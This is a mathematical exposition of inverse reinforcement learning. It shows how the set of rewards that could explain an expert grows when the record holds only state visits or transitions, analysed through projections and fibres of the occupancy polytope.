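# Which rewards can explain an expert whose actions are not observed: projections of the occupancy polytope

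## Occupancy measures and the rewards that make an expert optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent is usually an "expert" whose competence the researcher takes for granted, and its goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse problem to a 1998 paper by Russell. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal.

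Knowing an expert's reward can be useful where copying the expert's behaviour can fail. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, mention demonstrations that come from a simulator while the learner has to work in the real world. A learner who knew the reward could plan afresh there. However, the behaviour never determines the reward uniquely. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert, and many less trivial rewards usually fit too.

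Most of the theory assumes a record of both the situations the expert was in and the actions it took. Many records lack the actions. For example, a video of a car shows where the car went but not how the driver used the pedals. To work out how much larger the set of possible rewards becomes without the actions, we need to study projections of a polytope, and this requires an exact account of the case in which the record is complete.

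### The decision process

The standard model is a Markov decision process with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. An agent in state s picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The first state comes from a start distribution ν₀. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is strictly between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a larger expected total discounted reward.

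Unless stated otherwise, the researcher knows P and γ, the expert is exactly optimal, and every state is reachable, meaning that some policy visits it with positive probability.

### Policies as points

The occupancy measure of a policy is the normalised discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to one. Some papers leave it out, which only rescales the results below. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret μ as an average over time, weighted by a geometric distribution. If the process stops with probability 1−γ at each step, μ(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at the step where it stops.

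The expected reward at time t is the sum of r(s,a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over all pairs. Multiply by (1−γ)γᵗ, add over t, and take r outside the sum over time:

(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a) = r·μ

For any reward of the form r(s,a), the normalised return is the inner product of the reward and the policy's occupancy measure, a vector with |S||A| entries. The return therefore depends on the policy only through this vector.

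Not every probability vector is an occupancy measure, because the agent has to obey the dynamics. A visit to s' is either the first moment of a run or follows a move from some state. First moments contribute (1−γ)ν₀(s'). For later moments, the probability of being in s' at time t is the sum of P(s'|s,a) Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a), and shifting the time index back by one leaves a factor γ in front. Writing d(s') for the state marginal, the sum of μ(s',a) over actions, this gives one flow equation per state:

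d(s') = (1−γ) ν₀(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) μ(s,a)

The last sum runs over all pairs (s,a). Any non-negative vector μ that satisfies these |S| equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. One such policy is π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is positive, with any choice of action probabilities elsewhere. If Pπ is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under π, the equations become d = (1−γ)ν₀ + γPπᵀd. Since γ is below 1, their only solution is the state marginal of π, so μ is the occupancy measure of π. The flow equations and non-negativity therefore describe exactly the set of all occupancy measures, which is called the occupancy polytope M. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take this result from Puterman's 1994 textbook, as do Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Finding an optimal policy is then a linear program that maximises r·μ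 over M.

### The shape of the polytope

M lies in a space with |S||A| coordinates and satisfies |S| flow equations, which are linearly independent. If a combination of them with weights v(s) vanished, v(s) would equal γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') for every pair (s,a). Since γ < 1, this can hold at the state where |v| is largest only if v is zero. If every state is reachable, non-negativity does not reduce the dimension further, because a policy that gives every action positive probability in every state has an occupancy measure with all entries positive. So M has dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1), which matches the |A|−1 free probabilities a policy has at each state.

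The vertices of M are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which take a single action in each state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this in both directions. If the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy were a mixture of two other points of M, both points would be zero wherever the mixture is zero. Their policies would then take the same action as the original at every state they visit, so all three points would coincide. Conversely, every vertex of a polytope is the unique maximiser of some linear function. Here that function is a reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be that policy's occupancy measure.

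Karwowski and colleagues use a peeling argument to show that every point in M is a weighted average of deterministic points. They start with a policy that randomises and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one uses. From the first policy's occupancy measure, they subtract the largest multiple of the second's that leaves no entry negative. The remainder, once rescaled, is an occupancy measure that uses fewer actions. They repeat the step until nothing remains, and the subtracted multiples give the weighted average.

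If the start distribution ν₀ gives every state positive probability, each vertex of M belongs to exactly one deterministic policy. In that case d(s) ≥ (1−γ)ν₀(s) > 0 for every policy, so μ determines π everywhere and M has exactly |A|^|S| vertices. Otherwise several policies can share a point. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) makes the same observation for finite-horizon problems, where policies that differ only in states they never reach have identical frequency vectors.

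Changing the starting distribution can change the shape of M without changing its dimension. Consider a process with two states, X and Y. In X, action a leads back to X and action b leads to Y; in Y, both actions lead back to Y. Suppose γ = 1/2 and every run starts in X. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that take a in X never reach Y, so both have μ(X,a) = 1. The other two have μ(X,b) = 1/2 and put the remaining 1/2 on whichever action they take in Y. M is therefore a triangle. If half the runs start in Y instead, the two policies that take a in X have different occupancy measures, and M is a quadrilateral, still of dimension 2.

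### The normal cone and its certificate

A reward picks out the part of M that lies furthest in the direction r. Inverse reinforcement learning turns this round by fixing the expert's point μᴱ and asking for the directions in which no point of M lies further. Those directions form the normal cone of M at μᴱ:

N(μᴱ) = { r : r·μᴱ ≥ r·μ for every μ in M }

This is the feasible reward set, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as the entire set of objectives the expert may be pursuing. It is a cone because it contains all positive multiples and sums of its rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formulation in these terms, but also requires the entries of r to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixes the scale and loses little, since adding a constant and rescaling brings any reward in the cone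 into the restricted set.

The definition compares the expert with every other policy, which is impractical as a test. Linear-programming duality replaces all those comparisons with one certificate. Choose any number v(s) for each state, multiply the flow equation of each state by its number, and add the equations up. For every μ in M,

Σ μ(s,a) [v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s')] = (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s)

The right-hand side does not depend on μ. Let w(s,a) be the amount by which the bracket exceeds r(s,a), and suppose that w is nowhere negative. Substituting gives

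r·μ = (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) − w·μ

No policy's return can then exceed the first term on the right, and a policy reaches it exactly when w·μ = 0. Because neither w nor μ has negative entries, this happens only if w(s,a) = 0 at every pair with μ(s,a) > 0. Finding such a v and w for μᴱ proves that the expert is optimal.

A certificate always exists for an optimal expert. Let v(s) be the largest discounted return that any policy can obtain from state s under r. Bellman's equation, the standard recursion for optimal values, makes v(s) the maximum over actions of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s'). Then w(s,a) is what an agent loses by taking a once and behaving optimally afterwards, so it is never negative. The best achievable normalised return is (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s), and an expert that attains it has w·μᴱ = 0. The feasible reward set therefore consists of all rewards of the form

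r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') − w(s,a)

where v is arbitrary, w(s,a) ≥ 0 everywhere, and w(s,a) = 0 wherever μᴱ(s,a) > 0.

Kim and colleagues state the same condition as a zero duality gap, where the gap is w·μᴱ. If the demonstrator is suboptimal by at most ε, they allow a gap of up to ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general theorem that also covers safety constraints and regularised objectives. Without these, it reduces to the formula above. For finite horizons, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses an equivalent expression in which v becomes a value function for each time step and w becomes the negative of the advantage function.

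### Shaping and penalties

Adding the first part of the formula, v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s'), to a reward changes the normalised return of every policy by the same amount, (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s), so it does not affect which policies are optimal. These terms form a linear space of dimension |S|, by the independence argument used above for the flow equations.

They are known in the literature as potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s', where Φ is a function of the state. Along a run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions do not affect. Averaging the addition over the next state gives the v-term with v = −Φ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged.

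If every state is reachable, these are also the only changes r for which both r and −r are in the cone. For any such r, μᴱ both maximises and minimises r·μ over M, so r·μ is constant on M. Then r is perpendicular to every direction in which M extends. The vectors with that property are exactly the linear combinations of the flow equations' coefficient vectors, which are the v-terms. They form the cone's lineality space, the largest linear subspace it contains. Restricting the form of the reward removes some of these changes and keeps others.

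Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only under the dynamics P used to define it. Under different transition probabilities, the same added term no longer affects every policy equally and can change which one is best. This seriously limits the transfer of learned rewards to new dynamics. In a regularised setting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learned rewards generalise to a neighbourhood of new transition laws and to arbitrary safety constraints only if they match the expert's reward up to an additive constant.

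The second part of the formula, w, holds the action penalties. An action the expert never plays can be arbitrarily worse than the first part of the formula requires, while any action it does play must have zero penalty. Metelli and colleagues point out that these constraints depend only on which actions the expert plays, not on how often it plays them, because an optimal expert gives positive probability only to optimal actions.

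Suppose the expert visits every state and uses k(s) different actions in state s. Counting the shaping terms and the free penalties on unused actions, the cone has dimension |S| + Σ (|A| − k(s)). For a deterministic expert this is |S||A|, the dimension of the whole reward space, so a typical reward in the set can change slightly in any direction without leaving it. An expert that uses every action in every state leaves only the shaping terms, which is a smaller set of rewards, but under all of them the expert has no preference among its actions.

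### One state, two actions

With a single state, every action leads back to the same state, so the occupancy measure is the pair of action probabilities. M is the line segment from (1,0) to (0,1). Let the expert always take the second action, so that μᴱ = (0,1), and let γ = 0.9. The v-term is (1−0.9)v for both actions, so shaping can only add a constant. The condition w(a₂) = 0 gives v = r(a₂)/0.1, and therefore w(a₁) = r(a₂) − r(a₁).

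| r(a₁) | r(a₂) | v | w(a₁) | Expert optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 2 | yes |
| −10 | −1 | −10 | 9 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 | yes, and so is every other policy |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | −2 | no |

The first two rewards differ only by shaping, and the third has a heavier penalty. The cone is the half-plane r(a₂) ≥ r(a₁), whose edge is the line of constant rewards. If the expert took the first action even 1% of the time, the cone would contain only that line.

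The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that the expert is exactly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the reward (0,2) in this setting and add a bonus for randomness, the entropy term common in practical algorithms. The best policy is then roughly (0.12, 0.88). A researcher who knows about the bonus recovers the true reward up to a constant, but one who treats the expert as exactly optimal gets the line r(a₁) = r(a₂), which does not contain the true reward.

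### Optimal from the start, or optimal everywhere

Ng and Russell's original inequalities look different because they eliminate v and because their reward R depends on the state alone. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state, and write P₁ and Pₐ for the transition matrices of action 1 and another action a. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every a, each entry of

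(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is non-negative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from Bellman's equation: the reward R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out, and only the expected value of the next state is left to compare. The formula with v and w gives the same answer. Setting w to zero on action 1 gives v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and the penalty on action a is then γ(P₁ − Pₐ)v, which must not be negative.

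The inequalities differ from the normal cone mainly in that they apply at every state, including states the expert never enters. The normal cone requires only that the expert do as well as possible from the start distribution. Like the inequalities, the feasible set defined by Metelli and colleagues requires that no action at any state and time improve on the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish the two notions and note that optimality from the start distribution is equivalent to optimality at the states the expert visits with positive probability. Requiring optimality at every state generally gives a smaller set of rewards, but the two sets are equal when the expert visits every state, which a start distribution with full support guarantees.

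The process with X and Y, with every run starting in X, shows how much the two definitions of optimality can differ. Suppose the expert's policy is to take action a in both states, so it stays in X forever and never acts in Y. Let r(X,a) = 1, r(X,b) = 0 and r(Y,a) = 0, and vary r(Y,b). With γ = 1/2, staying in X is worth 2, and going to Y to take b forever is worth r(Y,b). The expert is therefore optimal from the start if r(Y,b) ≤ 2, but optimal at every state only if r(Y,b) ≤ 0, because otherwise b is better than a in Y. When 0 < r(Y,b) ≤ 2, the reward is accepted in papers that require optimality only from the start and rejected in papers that require it at every state.

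A record of behaviour from X contains no evidence about the plan for Y, even if it includes the actions. The start-distribution version is therefore the one that fits demonstrations, and "feasible reward set" refers to that version from here on. The reward in Y still matters because the penalty w(X,b) must be non-negative, which limits r(Y,b) to at most 2.

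## What state visits and state transitions leave out about actions

With a record of both states and actions, a researcher can estimate every entry of the expert's occupancy measure μᴱ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the policy by counting how often the expert took action a in state s and dividing by the number of visits to s. Without the actions, the researcher can't make the first count, but can still count visits to each state and, if the record keeps the states in order, moves from each state to the next. Both of these counts estimate linear functions of μᴱ, so the researcher can estimate a projection of the expert's point in M.

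### The two projections

The first projection is the state marginal, which already appeared in the flow equations:

d(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a)

The transition marginal is the discounted frequency of moving from s to s':

ρ(s,s') = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, sₜ₊₁ = s')

An agent that takes action a in state s moves to s' with probability P(s'|s,a), whatever happened earlier. The transition marginal is therefore also linear in μ:

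ρ(s,s') = Σₐ μ(s,a) P(s'|s,a)

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) defines both marginals in this normalised form. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) omits the factor 1−γ and adds a joint measure over s, a and s', equal to μ(s,a)P(s'|s,a). Summing this joint measure over actions gives ρ. When P is known, the joint measure contains the same information as μ.

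The formula for d has only zeros and ones as coefficients, so it is the same in every process with the same states and actions. The coefficients in the formula for ρ are transition probabilities, so the same μ would give a different ρ under different dynamics. Gangwani and colleagues show why this matters with an expert that crosses a grid along its main diagonal and a learner that can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner can pass through all of the expert's states, but none of its policies has the expert's transition marginal, because that marginal is positive on diagonal moves. When the researcher knows the expert's own dynamics, at least one point of M always matches the data.

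Unordered states are enough to estimate d. If a researcher follows each of many runs, stops with probability 1−γ at each step, and photographs the state at that moment, the share of photographs that show state s estimates d(s). If the photographs also have time stamps, the researcher can estimate the distribution of the state at each time. These distributions can sometimes determine the moves between states, because the same policy turns each one into the next. The marginal d sums over all times, so it does not contain this information.

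Ordered trajectories give ρ. Dividing the number of moves from s to s' by the number of visits to s estimates the probability that the expert's next state is s', which is

Pπ(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

and multiplying this by d(s) gives ρ(s,s'). One might hope that longer stretches of a trajectory would contain more information about the actions. They do not if the policy depends only on the current state. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, show that two policies produce the same distribution over whole sequences of states, from every starting state, if and only if they have the same one-step probabilities. The transition marginal therefore contains everything that state trajectories of any length can show about such a policy in the states it visits.

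The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that match the expert's state transitions and others that match only its state visits. A method may match only state visits even when its data also give the order of the states. For example, *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) starts from state trajectories but compares the learner with the expert on state visits alone.

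### What visits determine about moves

We can write ρ as a table with a row for each state the agent leaves and a column for each state it enters. Every visit to s is followed by a transition to some state, so the row for s adds up to d(s), and ρ therefore determines d.

In the other direction, d determines the column totals. The total for column s' is the discounted frequency of arriving in s', and the flow equation relates it to d:

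d(s') = (1−γ) ν₀(s') + γ Σₛ ρ(s,s')

A researcher who knows d, ν₀ and γ can solve this for the sum. The state marginal therefore determines how often the expert leaves and enters each state, but usually not how often it moves from one particular state to another. Similarly, knowing how many people left and arrived in each city doesn't tell you how many travelled from one particular city to another.

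Suppose a process has two states, X and Y. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other, and half the runs start in each state. An expert that always stays and one that always switches both have d = (½,½), but the first has ρ(X,X) = ρ(Y,Y) = ½ and zeros elsewhere, while the second has ρ(X,Y) = ρ(Y,X) = ½. The two experts never take the same action in the same state. Pooled state visits still cannot distinguish them, but one recorded transition is enough to do so.

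### The fibre

The fibre of an observed marginal is the set of all occupancy measures in M that have this marginal. It contains μᴱ and the occupancy measure of every other expert that would have produced the same data. Fixing the marginal imposes linear equations on μ, so the fibre is a slice of M and is itself a polytope. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures that fit the data therefore fits too. The transition fibre lies inside the state fibre because occupancy measures with the same ρ also have the same d.

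In the example with X and Y, let p_X and p_Y be the probabilities of switching in each state. When d = (½,½), the flow equation for X becomes

½ = (1−γ)/2 + γ [½(1−p_X) + ½p_Y]

which simplifies to p_X = p_Y. The polytope M is a quadrilateral here, and the state fibre is the line segment across it from "always stay" to "always switch". The data allow any amount of switching, as long as it is equal in the two states.

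The transition fibre has a simpler structure because its conditions do not connect different states. Suppose the expert visits s. Another policy fits the observed moves out of s if

Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) = Σₐ πᴱ(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

for every s'. If this holds at all the states the expert visits, the two policies move between states in the same way, so they have the same d and the flow equations hold automatically. A researcher can therefore list the possible action probabilities for each visited state separately and combine them freely.

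In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), Torabi, Warnell and Stone define the set of all valid transition marginals, which is the projection of M. They prove that two versions of their learning problem lead to the same transition marginal, but note that the resulting policies may differ. The occupancy measures of those policies lie in the same fibre of the projection.

### When transitions determine the action frequencies

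The row of an action a in state s is the list of its next-state probabilities, P(·|s,a). The transition projection loses no information about actions exactly when the rows of the available actions are linearly independent at every state.

The observed numbers ρ(s,·) are a sum of the rows at s, weighted by the entries μ(s,a). Independence is enough because only one set of weights on independent rows can give that sum, so ρ determines μ.

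For the converse, suppose the rows at some state s are dependent. Then there are numbers x(a), not all zero, for which Σₐ x(a)P(s'|s,a) = 0 at every s'. Adding these equations over s' gives Σₐ x(a) = 0, because each row sums to one. A policy that uses every action in every state has an occupancy measure μ whose entries are all positive, so adding a small multiple of x(a) to each μ(s,a) keeps them positive. This change does not affect d or ρ, and the flow equations depend on μ only through these two marginals. The result is therefore a different point of M with the same transition marginal.

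The same argument gives the number of lost dimensions. Let A(s) be the set of actions available in s, and let rank_s be the number of linearly independent rows there. The possible vectors x at s form a space of dimension |A(s)| − rank_s, and each of them is a direction in which M extends. M has dimension Σₛ|A(s)| − |S|, so its image under the transition projection has dimension

Σₛ rank_s − |S|

and a generic fibre has dimension

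Σₛ (|A(s)| − rank_s)

"Generic" here includes every expert that takes every action with positive probability in every state. An expert that never takes some actions lies on the boundary of M, where the fibre can be smaller.

Montúfar and colleagues reach the same count from robotics. They ask how simple a robot's controller can be while still producing every behaviour that the robot's body and surroundings allow. When the controller has access to the state, they give the dimension of the set of behaviours as the sum over states of the rank of the differences between rows. Because each row sums to one, this rank is rank_s − 1, and the sum agrees with the formula above. They also find that the policies that produce a generic behaviour form a polytope, whose dimension is |S|(|A|−1) minus the dimension of the set of behaviours. A large polytope helps a robot designer because every policy in it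 produces the same behaviour and some are much simpler than others. In inverse reinforcement learning, a larger polytope means that more experts fit the same data.

A record with actions can determine every free probability in a policy, while state trajectories determine Σₛ rank_s − |S| independent values. Cao and colleagues also use the record with actions to estimate the dynamics P(s'|s,a), by counting which states follow each state and action. This estimate isn't possible without actions, so P has to be learned from another source.

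The row condition is weaker than requiring each move to reveal which action the expert took. Suppose two actions have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Either action can lead to either next state, so a single move never identifies the action with certainty. But if the expert goes to the first next state 55% of the time, it must take each action half the time, because 0.9p + 0.2(1−p) = 0.55 only at p = ½, where p is the probability of taking the first action. With a finite record, the precision of this inference depends on how different the rows are. If they were (0.51, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.50), switching entirely from one action to the other would change the probability of reaching the first next state by only one percentage point.

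Yang and colleagues prove that imitation from states and imitation from state-action pairs have the same objective when the dynamics are "injective", meaning that the next state is certain and only one action produces each transition. This condition is sufficient for a lossless projection but not necessary, as the example with random moves shows. In deterministic dynamics, each row has a single entry of 1, so the rows are independent exactly when no two actions lead to the same next state.

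Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, also require a single action per feasible transition in a deterministic environment. They present this as much weaker than injectivity because one action may produce different transitions from different states. Yang and colleagues' proof already allows that, since it concerns only the number of actions that connect a fixed s to a fixed s'. In a finite deterministic process, both conditions are equivalent to having independent rows.

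### How actions become indistinguishable

When the rows at a state are dependent, different actions or mixtures of actions produce the same distribution over next states, which is called action aliasing.

Exact duplicate actions are the simplest case. Yang and colleagues mention robot hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. They also build duplicates into a gridworld, a maze of square cells in which an agent moves left, right, up or down, by giving each direction up to 11 equivalent actions. At that maximum, a cell with four open neighbours has 44 actions but only four different rows, so that cell alone adds 40 dimensions to a generic fibre. In each direction, the original action has a penalty of 1 and the others have a penalty of 5. The choice among them therefore affects the return, but state trajectories don't show which one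 the agent chose.

Two actions can also be duplicates in some states but not in others. In many gridworlds, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so the two blocked moves in a corner are duplicates. The same two moves have different effects in the middle of the grid.

Aliasing can occur even when no two actions are identical. Suppose one action leads left, another leads right, and a third leads left or right with equal probability. An expert that always takes the third action produces the same transition probabilities as one that chooses between the first two by a fair coin toss. A researcher who sees only the states cannot tell whether the randomness comes from the expert or from the environment.

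If a state has more actions than possible next states, some aliasing is unavoidable. When state s has at most m possible next states, its matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per action, has rank at most m, so at least |A(s)| − m dimensions are lost. Montúfar and colleagues expect few possible next states in physical systems and give the example of a robot's knee, which can move only to adjacent positions in one time step. With two possible next states, each action's row is determined by the probability of reaching the first. If three actions have different probabilities, the row with the middle probability is a mixture of the other two.

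With three or more next states, aliasing can affect mixtures even when no action is equivalent to a mixture of the others. Consider four actions with these rows:

(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, 0, 1), (0, ½, ½)

The next-state distributions of the four actions are the corners of a parallelogram, in order around its edge. Its diagonals cross at their midpoints, so an expert who mixes the first and third actions equally has the same effect as one who mixes the second and fourth equally. Both experts reach the three next states with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, though they have no action in common.

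How common aliasing is in robots depends on what counts as an action. Cheng and colleagues use the Euler–Lagrange equation, which relates a robot's positions, velocities and accelerations to the forces on its joints. Given the positions and velocities before and after a step, the equation yields a unique force, so they conclude that each feasible transition has one action. Their result applies to a continuous setting and treats the net force as the action. If the actions are instead commands to several motors, and different combinations of commands can produce the same net force, then one transition can have several actions, as with Yang and colleagues' robot hand.

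### One state with four actions

Let a state have two possible next states, L and R, and four actions with these probabilities of reaching them:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (½, ½), d = (1, 0)

In this example only, the letter d stands for an action and not for the state marginal. Action d duplicates a, and action c is an equal mixture of a and b. The rank is 2. A policy has three free probabilities at this state, but the transitions show only one number, the frequency q of moving to L:

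q = p_a + p_d + ½p_c

For generic q, the policies that give the same transitions form a two-dimensional fibre. Choosing p_c and p_d determines p_a = q − ½p_c − p_d and p_b = 1 − q − ½p_c, and the choice is valid if none of the four is negative. The table lists the corners of the fibre for five values of q. Every other policy in a fibre is a weighted average of the corners in its row.

| q | Policies at the corners | Shape |
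|---|---|---|
| 1 | always a; always d | line segment |
| ¾ | ¾ a and ¼ b; ¾ d and ¼ b; ½ a and ½ c; ½ d and ½ c | quadrilateral |
| ½ | always c; ½ a and ½ b; ½ d and ½ b | triangle |
| ¼ | ¼ a and ¾ b; ¼ d and ¾ b; ½ b and ½ c | triangle |
| 0 | always b | single point |

No corner uses more actions than the rank, which is two here. This holds in general because, if a policy in the fibre uses actions with dependent rows, shifting probability among them in either of two opposite directions leaves the transitions unchanged, so the policy lies between two others and is not a corner. Montúfar and colleagues rely on a related fact to keep controllers small. They also pick the most random policy from each fibre. For q = ½, this policy has the same transitions as an expert that always takes c, but it takes a and d about 18.5% of the time each, c about 26% and b about 37%.

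### Experts that take a single action

The rank condition concerns whether the projection separates every pair of experts. A particular expert can still be identifiable when the condition fails, as the last line of the table shows. An agent that always moves to R must be taking b, because every other action sometimes leads to L.

A policy can reproduce action b's row only by always taking b, because that row is an extreme point of the set of all mixtures of rows and no other action has the same row. If a policy reproduced b's row while sometimes taking other actions, removing b's share and rescaling the rest would give b's row as a mixture of the other actions' rows. An extreme point is a mixture only of copies of itself, so those actions would have the same row as b, which contradicts the assumption that no other action does.

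An expert that always takes action a fails this test because d duplicates a, and an expert that always takes c fails because the row for c lies between two others. In the parallelogram example, all four actions pass, so a researcher can identify any expert that takes a single action. The rows are still dependent, and many experts that randomise remain ambiguous.

Transitions therefore determine the occupancy measure of a deterministic expert exactly when, at every state it visits, the row of its action is extreme and no other action has the same row. For an expert that randomises, the condition at every visited state is that all the actions whose rows lie in the smallest face containing its next-state distribution, among the faces of the set of mixtures, must have independent rows.

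Cao and colleagues note that an optimal agent typically uses only one action in each state, so deterministic experts are an important case. But an optimal expert's actions may still not be identifiable, because the best action's transition row may equal another action's row or be a mixture of other actions' rows. One visited state where this happens is enough for the fibre to contain more than one point.

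State visits alone can leave an expert ambiguous even when transitions identify it. In the process with X and Y, the rows for staying and switching are extreme and have no duplicates, so transitions identify all four deterministic experts. The state marginal identifies only two of them. An expert that stays in X and switches in Y spends as much time in X as any policy can, and no other policy achieves the same d(X). The expert that switches in X and stays in Y is identifiable for the same reason. "Always stay" and "always switch" both have d(X) = ½, in the middle of the possible range, so they share a fibre, which is the whole segment between them.

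## How missing actions enlarge the set of possible rewards

A researcher who can't tell "always stay" from "always switch" can't rule out the rewards that would explain either one. The same problem can arise whenever the fibre contains more than one point. It is worst when the reward r(s,a) may depend on the action, because experts that leave the same record can then earn different rewards.

### The enlarged and robust sets

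Let F be the fibre of the observed marginal, which may be d or ρ. Every point μ in F has its own normal cone N(μ), the set of rewards under which that expert would be optimal. The enlarged reward set is the union of these cones, and the robust reward set is their intersection:

enlarged set = ⋃ N(μ) over all μ in F

robust set = ⋂ N(μ) over all μ in F

A reward belongs to the enlarged set if at least one expert that fits the data is optimal under it, and to the robust set if all of them are. The true expert's point μᴱ is in F, so the feasible reward set N(μᴱ) is one of the cones in both formulas. Therefore

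robust set ⊆ N(μᴱ) ⊆ enlarged set

These definitions can also be stated geometrically. For any reward, the optimal occupancy measures form a face of M, as *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes for finite-horizon processes whose losses change between episodes. A reward is in the enlarged set if its optimal face intersects the fibre, and in the robust set if that face contains the whole fibre. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) use "partial inverse optimisation" for the problem of finding an objective that makes at least one completion of a partly observed decision optimal. The same condition defines the enlarged set.

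Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define a similar pair of sets for a different gap in the data. They assume the researcher sees the expert's actions but doesn't know the dynamics at state-action pairs outside the dataset. Their "sub-feasible" set contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal for every transition model that agrees with the data, and their "super-feasible" set contains those under which the expert is optimal for at least one such model. They prove that these are the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that a researcher can learn from such data.

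When the actions are missing, the enlarged set is the smallest set guaranteed to contain the true feasible set, and the robust set is the largest guaranteed to lie inside it. A method that receives only the exact marginal must return the same set for every expert in F. If its output always contains the true feasible set, that output must contain every N(μ) with μ in F, and therefore their union, which is the enlarged set. If its output always lies inside the true feasible set, it must be a subset of their intersection, which is the robust set.

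The transition fibre lies inside the state fibre, so pooled state visits give a union and an intersection over more cones than ordered transitions do. This extends the chain:

robust from d ⊆ robust from ρ ⊆ N(μᴱ) ⊆ enlarged from ρ ⊆ enlarged from d

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, anything that can be computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the source. Their theorem assumes that the data is a function of the reward, which doesn't quite fit an exactly optimal expert, because a reward with several optimal policies doesn't determine which of them the expert follows. The argument from fibres doesn't need this assumption.

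The true reward must be in the enlarged set, but it may well be outside the robust set, because only one of the experts in F is real and the true reward need not be compatible with the others. The robust set therefore should not be read as the rewards that the evidence supports most strongly. Kim and colleagues also intersect feasible sets, one for each of several demonstrators, and show that the intersection shrinks as they add demonstrators. In their case all the demonstrators exist, so the true reward has to be compatible with each one.

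### The corners of the fibre are enough

A fibre F with more than one point has infinitely many, but the union of the cones N(μ) over all μ in F equals the union over the vertices of F. Suppose r is in N(μ) for some μ in F, and write μ as a weighted average of vertices of F with positive weights. Since μ is optimal in M under r, none of these vertices has a higher return than μ. Their weighted average return equals the return of μ, so each of them is also optimal, and r is in its cone.

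The enlarged set is a finite union of polyhedral cones, because the polytope F has finitely many vertices and finitely many linear inequalities define each normal cone. F is a slice that may cut through the middle of M, so its vertices need not be vertices of M, and some of the cones may correspond to experts that randomise.

The robust set is simpler because it is a single cone. Let μ̄ be the average of the vertices of F. If μ̄ is optimal under r, then so is every vertex of F, by the argument above, and hence every point of F. The robust set is therefore N(μ̄). The policy of μ̄ uses every action that any expert in the fibre uses. By the normal cone decomposition that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, the robust set consists of the shaping terms plus arbitrary penalties on the state-action pairs that no expert in the fibre uses.

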